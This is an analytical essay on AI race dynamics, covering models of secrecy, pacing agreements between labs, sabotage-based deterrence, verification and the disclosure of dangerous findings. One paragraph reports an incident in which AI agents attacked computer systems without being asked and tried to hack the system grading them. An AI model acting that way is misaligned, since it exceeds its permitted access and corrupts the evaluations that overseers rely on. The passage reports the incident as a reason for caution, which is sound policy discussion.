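It isn't obvious where AI is on this scale. Developers have made much of their progress by adding compute, and that progress is fairly predictable, which suggests a decisive race. But if the last step to general AI needs a new idea, the outcome could still depend on luck. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that top AI labs have published results about their capabilities while investing significantly in safety, which the original model would not predict. This is suggestive, though a lab may have other reasons to invest in safety, such as customers who want a reliable product. They also caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

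A wide gap may not always calm a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard may risk using the unsafe technology while it is still behind. In that case, catching up can lower the risk to everyone.

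People in an experiment also took more risks when they were behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), more than 300 participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players who had just seen their opponent choose the unsafe option had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing it themselves. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose it, but this result was only just statistically significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

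The evidence is weak because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, not a shared disaster. They could always see each other's moves, so the experiment did not test whether hiding those moves would have made them more careful.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that a race is most dangerous when the rivals are nearly level. In its model, two states can either pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unlike in the earlier models, the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they think that harm would be very large. Uncertainty about how much capability superintelligence requires makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither state is sure that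 racing would succeed. But the model assumes that both states know how far apart they are, and the paper leaves uncertainty about the gap to future work.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

In all these models, a team that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the range of possible values and how likely each one is, so its estimates are right on average. But in two of the best-known technology races of the twentieth century, a government was badly wrong about its rival.

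The Allies started work on an atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had a nuclear programme, but by mid-1942 its officials had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. The Allies didn't know this, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about German progress helps explain why the Americans put speed before safety. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some remained uneasy until after the first test. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

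Secrecy led the Germans to make the opposite mistake. The news of Hiroshima surprised German physicists, so they had evidently underestimated the Americans. The Germans saw little need to hurry, while the Americans rushed to beat a rival that had largely given up.

The Americans kept working on the atomic bomb after learning that they had overestimated Germany's progress. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after hearing this, but almost nobody else did. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. Fear of Germany may have been necessary to start the project, but by then it had other purposes, including the war with Japan.

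In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union encouraged the mistaken American belief in a "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leadership hoped that the Americans would think themselves far behind, decide against an arms race and give way on foreign policy. The US Air Force did believe it was far behind, and estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of such missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

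Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how a country that thinks it is behind takes more risks when capabilities are hidden. They suggest the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its capabilities. This is plausible for the first few years, but most of the build-up came later. The United States went from 40 missiles to over 1,000 between 1961 and 1965, after it had learned it was ahead. The case also fits awkwardly with their model, which is about developing a dangerous new technology, because most of the missile race involved building more of an existing one.

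The models can be extended to cover mistakes like these. Suppose A has a capability of 1.5, as in the earlier example with public capabilities, but is wrong about B's. If B has 0.5 and A believes it has 1.4, A cuts its safety to 0.1. The risk of disaster is then 90%, although A would have won with complete safety. If B has 1.4 and A believes it has 0.5, A takes every precaution and scores 0.5. If B knows about A's mistake, it can win with a safety level just under 0.9, so the risk is only about 10%, compared with 90% if both had known the truth.

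In this example, the danger comes from overestimating a rival. Underestimating one makes the race safer, but the side that does so loses its lead. This holds only if A never discovers its mistake. If A found out halfway through, it might panic and cut more corners than if it had known all along. The American reaction to Sputnik, the first satellite, was a little like this. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he changed his priorities, and the first American satellite was in orbit less than four months later.

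AI developers could either underestimate or overestimate their rivals. A developer that judges a rival by its released models will miss any progress the rival has made since. One that knows about this lag may overcorrect and imagine a secret system much better than the real one. Companies also have a commercial reason to exaggerate, since investors like to hear that they are ahead. A government that believed such claims could end up racing against capabilities that don't exist, much as the US Air Force raced against the missiles Khrushchev falsely claimed to be mass-producing.

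### Would rivals change course at all?

In his essay on secret training, Daniel Kokotajlo writes that he used to expect news of AI milestones to make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can whatever they are told. If he is right, a developer can't justify secrecy by saying that it keeps rivals from racing harder.

A version of this view holds in the original model. When skill matters very little, as in the row above where μ is 0.2, the risk is at least 90% under every information condition. Teams that have already given up nearly all their safety can give up little more when they hear bad news. The two historical cases also give Kokotajlo some support, since the United States kept going at full speed after learning that its rival was far behind.

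However, a company may spend all the money it can raise and buy every chip it can get, yet still test its AI systems for months before using them widely. Alarming news about a rival could lead it to shorten those tests, and in the race models, care is what teams give up. Kokotajlo may well be right about effort, but this doesn't show that news about rivals has no effect on safety.

Some developers also say that their speed depends on what others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin*. Neither answer was a commitment, and Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. But if the answers were sincere, whether these companies slow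 down would depend on what they believe about their rivals.

Hassabis and Amodei were talking about what their rivals do, whereas the three information conditions concern only how capable the rivals are. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can watch a rival cut corners and respond. The same is true of the more recent model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which Fudenberg and Koh describe as adding market structure to the same kind of one-off game. The number of competitors matters most in that model. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, and above a certain number, firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that secrecy does further harm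 if firms can respond to each other over time, because hidden progress makes it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

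## Hidden progress and agreements to slow down

Pacing means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of July 28, employees of the leading AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. More than 1,200 people had signed within two days and 1,386 by mid-September, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not say that anyone should use it yet. They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

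In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system that graded them. By pacing, he means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm this, not halting training. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

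Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require such evaluators everywhere and limit how fast AI may improve itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

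Rivals can do little to check that delay from outside, and they may also doubt the motive for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A company that is ahead has an interest in everyone slowing down together. Evaluators could show whether it was keeping its promise, but not whether the rules were fair to competitors that trail it.

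### A model of two firms that can slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Their model has two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), whereas each developer in the race models discussed so far makes a single choice. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds.

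Meanwhile, a safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It could then strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time, may grow as capability rises further above the threshold. In this model, pacing means both firms advance at exactly *g*, staying right at the threshold.

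The outcome depends mainly on how large the hazard is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation where each company does better by defecting, although all would prefer that nobody did. At low risk, the firms in the model don't face that dilemma, because they earn more if they all race than if they all slow down, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. The rest of the world might still prefer that they slow down.

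At moderate risk, both firms would prefer pacing, but they can still end up racing because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows to the pace of safety progress while its rival keeps racing, then resumes racing once the rival catches up. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. At high risk, pacing still works, and a leader at the threshold does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

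### How much secrecy an agreement can survive

In the model so far, each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm deploys its newest capabilities only after a fixed lag, *L*, and that until then these capabilities earn no profits, create no risk and stay hidden from the rival.

A firm that has promised to pace can therefore race for a time *L* before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can punish it only by racing from then on, which doesn't remove the lead. So the agreement holds only if a firm would do worse by cheating than by pacing, even with the head start.

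If the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ, the payoff from cheating is

B(*L*) = 1/*a* − e^(−*aL*) (1/*a* − 1/*b*),

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ. The payoff from pacing is 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). Here α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it, and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. Payoffs are in multiples of the firm's starting profit per unit of time. The formula is easier to read at its extremes. If the rival responds at once, cheating pays 1/*b*. If the rival never notices, it pays 1/*a*, which is more. A longer lag moves the payoff from the lower figure towards the higher one.

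Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8. One more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by about 2.7, while one more unit for its rival cuts the firm's profit by 39%. Pacing is worth 1.82. The table shows what cheating is worth at different hazards, and the longest lag, *L*\*, at which the agreement holds.

| Hazard (λ) | Cheating if the rival responds at once | Cheating if the rival never notices | Longest lag at which pacing holds (*L*\*) |
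|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 4.00 | None |
| 0.30 | 1.67 | 2.86 | 0.39 |
| 0.35 | 1.54 | 2.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 | 1.43 | 2.22 | 1.5 |
| 0.45 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.6 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.67 | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.20, cheating is worth more than the 1.82 from keeping the agreement, even if the rival responds immediately, so openness cannot save the agreement. At 0.55, cheating is worth less than 1.82 even if nobody ever finds out, so secrecy does no harm. When the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 to 0.5 here, the outcome depends on the lag before the rival responds. At a hazard of 0.35, for example, cheating is worth 1.71 with a lag of 0.5, so both firms keep their word, but it is worth 1.86 with a lag of 1, so each has a reason to cheat.

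An agreement survives more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a cheater is more likely to destroy its own profits. But firms act on how dangerous they think the technology is. A company that believes the hazard is 0.30 when it is really 0.45 will break an agreement it would be better off keeping.

Safety research also helps. At a hazard of 0.35, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the longest tolerable lag from 0.86 to about 2.5, because pacing becomes more beneficial and the cheater's lead grows more slowly. Greater patience has a smaller effect in this example, where cutting *r* from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the tolerable lag from 0.86 to 1.3.

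All these numbers are illustrative. The model's unit of time should not be read as a year, so *L*\* can't be compared directly with the lags of six weeks to six months that developers have shown in practice. If the unit were a year, a hazard of 0.35 would mean a 30% chance of disaster each year, and an *r* of 0.8 would mean that firms value next year's profits at less than half of this year's. Nobody has measured α or β for AI companies. The model is useful for distinguishing its three ranges, but much less useful for working out which one the industry is in.

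The model also leaves out things that could matter a great deal. It assumes that a hidden system neither speeds up research nor endangers anyone until its developer deploys it. If hidden systems did speed up research, a cheater could build a larger lead in the same time, and the tolerable lag would be shorter. If they were dangerous inside the company, cheating would be less attractive. The model also has no false alarms, whereas a real company might mistake a rival's lucky breakthrough for cheating and start a race. Finally, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, which is one of the things real developers disagree about most.

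Shortening the lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both firms are already racing, neither gains by slowing down alone, whatever the lag, because the risk depends on whichever firm is ahead. The firm that slows down would give up profit without making anyone safer. Somebody still has to get both firms to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators would help by revealing internal progress before deployment. In their model, this works only if the rival learns of the progress as well as the regulator.

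### When a rival might have stopped

A delay in detection can hide good behaviour as well as cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. When one stops, the other finds out only after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing therefore can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has recently stopped.

This puts the first firm to stop at a disadvantage. Its profits shrink because its technology stops improving while its rival's continues to improve, and the risk of disaster remains because the rival is still advancing. If the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, neither wants to stop first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes self-enforcing. If they could see each other's decisions immediately, both would stop by a definite point, since each would know the other was about to follow.

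Monitoring doesn't always have to be very fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, racing forever is self-enforcing only if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, even though a continuing race leads to disaster after an average of one unit. Stopping together is worth 10 in this example and racing forever about 1.2, so it is worth it for a firm to stop even if there is only a small chance that its rival will notice in time.

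Faster news still helps beyond that point. Each firm would rather stop second, so both may continue for a while, waiting for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that when monitoring is fast enough, the maximum expected overshoot past the stopping point shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

More transparency can backfire, however, if the firms hardly trust each other. Suppose each thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational and a 92% chance that it will never stop. If the average delay is more than about 2.3 units, two rational firms can still agree to stop on the same day. With a shorter delay, each loses little by carrying on past the agreed day until it has proof that the other has stopped. Both do this, so neither stops. Stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units.

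This trap seems fairly narrow. By the paper's formulas, it exists in this example only when firms put the chance that their rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster monitoring does not eliminate the chance of stopping. But the example is a reason to doubt that every small step towards openness helps, especially between governments that suspect each other of never intending to stop.

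### Sabotage as deterrence

Agreements between states are harder to enforce than agreements between companies in one country, because no court or regulator has authority over states. *America First*, an essay prompted by the employees' statement, argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model and asks whether it could slow down without China, which would avoid the need for an international agreement. Slowing down alone would be safe only while the American lead lasted. To know how long that would be, the US government would have to assess China's hidden systems as well as its released ones.

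Others want to prepare for a deal. The think tank IFP recommends that the American and Chinese governments use their existing talks on AI to work out how to check each other's compliance. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that suitable technology would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Amodei's November essay mentions American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline reveals only what each side chooses to report.

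Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on threats instead. They argue that a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage it. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that rivals would act because the state could endanger everyone by losing control of its AI, or threaten the survival of everyone else if it kept control. Because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage, they think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading powers.

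In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival punishes a cheater by starting to race, which leaves the cheater's lead in place. Sabotaging the cheater's data centres can take that lead away, so an agreement backed by sabotage might survive a longer lag. But the rival has to act before training is complete. After that, the developer can copy the model's weights to other sites, and destroying the original data centre no longer destroys the model.

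So the threat works only if rivals can find the project, tell roughly how far it has got and strike before it finishes. The state running the project must also expect them to manage this, or the threat won't deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider preparing cyberattacks on data centres a relatively straightforward technical task, and see messier problems in watching rival projects, defining the thresholds for escalation and keeping verification up to date. They also recommend making data centres transparent, communicating clearly about what would provoke which response, and building data centres far from cities so fewer people would die in an attack.

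One objection to MAIM is that a state with a poor view of its rival may attack too early or not at all. Suppose a government estimates that a rival's dominance would do it 100 units of harm, while a successful strike would do it 20, mostly through the risk of war. It should strike if it thinks a project has more than a 20% chance of soon achieving dominance. A government that could see clearly would put the chance close to 0 or 100% and would strike only real threats. A government that can't distinguish between projects might put it at 25% for all of them. It would then attack them all, even though three-quarters were harmless.

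If a strike meant a loss of 30 instead of 20, the same government would attack none of them, and a real bid for dominance would succeed. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that ambiguity can lead to a needless war or a failure of deterrence, and that a small change in the loss from a strike can determine which. Real governments would also disagree internally about both figures.

Better-hidden projects make both errors more likely, and MAIM gives governments more reason to hide theirs, since known data centres can become targets. They could put chips under a mountain, as Iran did with its centrifuges at Fordow, or spread them over many small sites. Either would slow their progress, so hiding is a more serious worry under an agreement to slow down than in an open race. Hidden progress inside a known company may be the more common problem for MAIM, since satellites can locate the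 company's data centres but can't show whether it is time to attack them.

It isn't clear how likely such attacks are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that analysts differ dramatically on this, and places Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think a preventive attack most likely. A strike on a nuclear power's main data centres could start a nuclear war, which is a strong reason to hesitate, but a government might accept that risk if it thought its survival was at stake.

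### Proving good intentions

A leading state could also try to persuade others that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this if it acquired AI far more powerful than anyone else's. Under the strategy they call restraint, the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if it easily could. They doubt that AI would necessarily give a country such power, but an adversary may attack because it believes AI would.

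The promise is hard to trust because it concerns a future in which the United States would be much stronger. Its good behaviour while other countries can retaliate is weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Leaders also change, so adversaries have to worry about the intentions of people who are not yet in office. Even the same leader may want different things once dominance is within reach.

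Governments often show that they are sincere by accepting a loss that an insincere government would not accept. Patell and Guest argue that this mostly fails here. Suppose the United States spent $100 billion purely to demonstrate goodwill. A government that secretly planned to dominate the world would have even more to gain from preventing an attack until it was ready, so it would spend the money too, and China would learn nothing about American intentions from the spending.

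A public promise at least creates a penalty for breaking it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to a state that no longer needed their cooperation. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about material deposits. The United States would place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its promise. The deposit would have to be worth more than dominance, however, and it is hard to think of an asset that valuable.

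The surest way to reassure an adversary would be to make an attack impossible, for example by using AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or reliably refuse to use them. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. An inspector would have to confirm that a model refused to help with an attack and that nobody had altered it since. The guarantee would also have to cover any successors the model helped build and any weapons that came out of its ordinary scientific work.

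Even if an adversary could check every known system, it would still need to know that there were no others. Patell and Guest count this among the hardest things to verify, because it might require tracking large amounts of compute across the United States to rule out secret data centres. Opening up the government's own projects would not be enough either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing system built by the company DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. An adversary might see a company's unannounced model the same way, even if the US government knew nothing about it.

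Reassurance doesn't have to be complete to prevent an attack. An adversary should attack only if it thinks that AI-enabled dominance is possible, that the United States is on course to achieve it and that the United States would use it ruthlessly. If it puts the chances at 50%, 50% and 90%, each given the ones before, the chance of all three is 22.5%. Persuading it that the chance of ruthless use is only 70% lowers the combined chance to 17.5%, below the 20% at which the government in the earlier example would attack. Patell and Guest make the same point without numbers, and suggest combining several weak measures, such as diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave.

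Secrecy has mixed effects on this calculation. An adversary that can't see how far the United States has got may set the second figure too low, which makes an attack less likely, but it may also set it too high. If the adversary later discovers a large hidden system, it will probably raise the last figure as well, since a country with no aggressive plans would have had less reason to hide the system.

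### What inspectors would learn

Inspections could reduce all these uncertainties, but an inspector who can prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also learn where to attack that state and how to copy its work.

The missile gap shows why a weak state might refuse inspections. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles. Inspectors who confirmed this would also have told the Americans where all four were, and a surprise attack might then have destroyed them. A state with hundreds of missiles has less to fear from inspection. Likewise, a country with a few large data centres risks more by revealing them than a country with dozens.

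The locations of the largest AI data centres are mostly known now, but inspectors would also reveal details such as which power lines and cooling systems a site can't run without. They would reveal more at military sites and smaller data centres, which a state may have kept secret for reasons unrelated to the agreement. An inspection system that has to rule out secret projects can't exempt these places.

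Some of this exposure is intentional under MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to see each other's projects well enough to threaten them. A government that accepts mutual vulnerability may be willing to reveal its sites, but if it regards its rival as reckless, revealing them would show that rival where to attack.

Secret methods are harder to protect than locations, because they may be worth more and a leak can't be undone. If algorithms keep improving about 3.5-fold a year, an inspector who learned a year's worth of a developer's unpublished methods could give a rival the equivalent of 3.5 times as many chips. That could easily outweigh the benefit of detecting a small violation. Patell and Guest also expect verification to be especially difficult where developers want to keep such methods from adversaries.

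Companies face a milder version of the problem. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic could pass the company's methods to OpenAI, but would not help anyone bomb Anthropic. Anthropic could also enforce a confidentiality agreement in court. This is a good reason to expect embedded evaluators to work within one country before anything similar works between the United States and China.

Until then, each government has to rely largely on spying. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their model weights much better, mainly from terrorists and other rogue actors, but they also want rival powers to be able to detect a bid for dominance. These aims conflict because many of the measures that keep out terrorists also keep out foreign intelligence services. If Chinese intelligence can already see what American developers are doing, as security staff there assume, it may know that they are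 not about to achieve dominance. A developer that shut the spies out would protect its models, but China would then have to guess how close that developer was to dominance.

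## Announcing a breakthrough or staying silent

A developer can announce its own progress before spies or inspectors reveal it. Deciding whether to do so is hardest when the breakthrough is dangerous. Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into hospital computers. If it warns the public, hospitals can repair their software, but competitors also learn what the model can do. Staying silent protects the company's lead but leaves the hospitals exposed.

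### A warning has two audiences

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this choice with two laboratories. Laboratory A finds evidence that its system has a dangerous ability. A can publish a warning, which takes some effort to prepare, or say nothing. In the warning, A proves that the danger is real but does not state how advanced its research is. Laboratory B then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up, for example by bringing forward a training run.

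Proof of danger gives B a reason to be careful. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a warning also suggests that A is ahead. That makes catching up more valuable to B, provided B could still close the gap. A lead that was out of reach would discourage B instead, much as a wide gap makes the race less intense in the models of Armstrong and colleagues.

The result depends on six numbers:

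- *q* is the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories.
- *u* is how likely A must be to be advanced before speeding up pays off for B.
- *b* is what a warning is worth to A, including the protection it brings and any reward for reporting.
- *K*_H is what A loses if B speeds up and A is advanced, and *K*_L is what A loses if it isn't.
- *C* is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Every cost between 0 and *C* is equally likely.

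Suppose *q* is 0.6, *u* is 0.4, *K*_H is 3, *K*_L is 1, *b* is 2.3 and *C* is 10. If B never sped up in response to warnings, both kinds of laboratory would issue them equally often, and 60% would come from advanced laboratories. Speeding up pays off above 40%, so B would want to do it. But if B always sped up after a warning, an advanced laboratory would gain 2.3 and lose 3 by issuing one, so it would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and B would have no reason to speed up.

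So B ends up responding some of the time. If it speeds up after a fraction *x* of warnings, an advanced laboratory reports only when its cost is below *b* − *K*_H*x*. In equilibrium, as long as *q* is above *u*, *x* is *b*/*b*† (or 1, if that is smaller), where

*b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L)/(*q* − *u*).

Here *b*† is 4.6, so B speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories report 8% of their dangerous findings and the others report 18%. Of every 100 dangerous findings, 60 come from advanced laboratories and lead to 4.8 warnings, while the other 40 lead to 7.2. So 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which is the level at which B gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

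### Subsidies and confidential channels

A government that wants more warnings could pay for them. The middle column of the table shows the results when a subsidy raises the value of a warning by half. In the right-hand column there is no subsidy, but a laboratory can also report to defenders without B finding out. This confidential report is worth 2.0 to the laboratory, slightly less than a public one, because it reaches fewer defenders.

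| | Public warnings only | With a subsidy | With a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories' findings reported publicly | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Advanced laboratories' findings reported confidentially | – | – | 10% |
| Other laboratories' findings reported publicly | 18% | 27% | 22% |
| Chance that B speeds up after a public warning | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| B's belief that the sender is advanced | 40% | 40% | 40% |
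| Share of all dangerous findings after which B speeds up | 6% | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The subsidy produces 50% more warnings, from the same mix of laboratories. But B now speeds up after three-quarters of warnings, so the share of findings that lead to a faster race more than doubles. An official who judged the subsidy by reading the published warnings would probably still call it a success.

Whether that makes the world less safe depends on how much a warning helps. In one of Ding's examples, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, while a rival that speeds up raises the chance by 4 points. With those figures, the average warning in the table lowers the risk by 1 point without the subsidy and leaves it unchanged with the subsidy. The safest value of *b* would be about 1.7, which is lower than even the unsubsidised value.

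If a laboratory's only benefit from a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because warning has drawbacks and the laboratory would otherwise stay silent. This is no longer guaranteed if warnings also bring it money or good publicity. The guarantee could also fail if a warning speeds up the race and endangers people whose losses the laboratory doesn't share.

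The confidential channel does much better. An advanced laboratory loses only 0.3 by reporting confidentially, so it stops warning publicly if it would lose more than that on average from B's response. B can therefore respond to at most 10% of warnings. With the channel, advanced laboratories report 20% of their findings instead of 8%. In Ding's worked example, which uses different numbers, adding a confidential channel made the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. But this assumes the channel never leaks.

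Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI companies. The exact 40% in every column also depends on B having a single threshold. If rivals differ in how easily they can speed up, a subsidy raises their belief somewhat as well as their response. The result that advanced laboratories hold back more is more robust because it requires only that they lose more when a rival speeds up. A law that made every laboratory publish its findings would remove this selection, but then 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and B would speed up after every warning.

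### Mythos Preview and its rivals

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not put it on general sale. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company said it had found thousands of vulnerabilities in a few weeks of testing. It started Project Glasswing to give access to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

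Defenders gained a lot from this. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. This is Anthropic's account of its own programme, and the flaws may not have been fixed. Still, the partners could hardly have begun if the company had told nobody about the model.

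Competitors noticed the announcement. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. One week after the announcement, OpenAI said it would expand a programme that gives security professionals fuller access to its models, from a limited group to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security tasks. The blogger Willison (2026) took this to be OpenAI's response to Mythos.

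That may be right, but the timing doesn't prove it. OpenAI had started the programme in February, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents the expansion as preparation for its own more capable models. *Fortune* had also revealed in March that Mythos Preview existed, so OpenAI could have been reacting for more than a week. Even if OpenAI did react, Anthropic had published test results along with its warning, so we can't tell whether OpenAI inferred Anthropic's progress from the danger, as in Ding's model, or from the scores. Wider access for defenders is also not the kind of speeding up the model describes.

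Later events suggest that rivals may copy caution too. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter with more than 100 other companies, warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in September followed the same pattern as Anthropic's on Mythos Preview. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)), similar to those OpenAI had added in April. Each company may have learned from the other, or both may have faced the same danger and taken the same obvious precaution. Ding's model excludes the first possibility, because B can only keep to its plan or speed up.

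Finding out whether a warning made a rival speed up would require the rival's training and release schedules from before the warning. Those schedules still wouldn't test the claim that advanced developers stay silent more often, because the public doesn't learn when a developer decides not to give a warning.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is better evidence that news of progress can change what a competitor does, because the company itself describes the effect. Since August 28, 2026, OpenAI had been training an internal model that did unusually well in mathematics. On September 1, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. They then set the model to work on all the open problems.

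The model's agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The rumour was wrong. It concerned the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof, when it offered them a joint announcement. A false report of a breakthrough had helped bring about a real one within four days. The mistaken belief in a missile gap had a similar effect on the United States. Staying silent doesn't guarantee that rivals will underestimate a developer, because rumours can exaggerate a result that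 an announcement would have stated accurately.

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denied this, saying that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release and that nobody accessed their user data. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats this as a question of trust, since researchers who use a developer's tools for unpublished work may be telling a competitor what they are doing.

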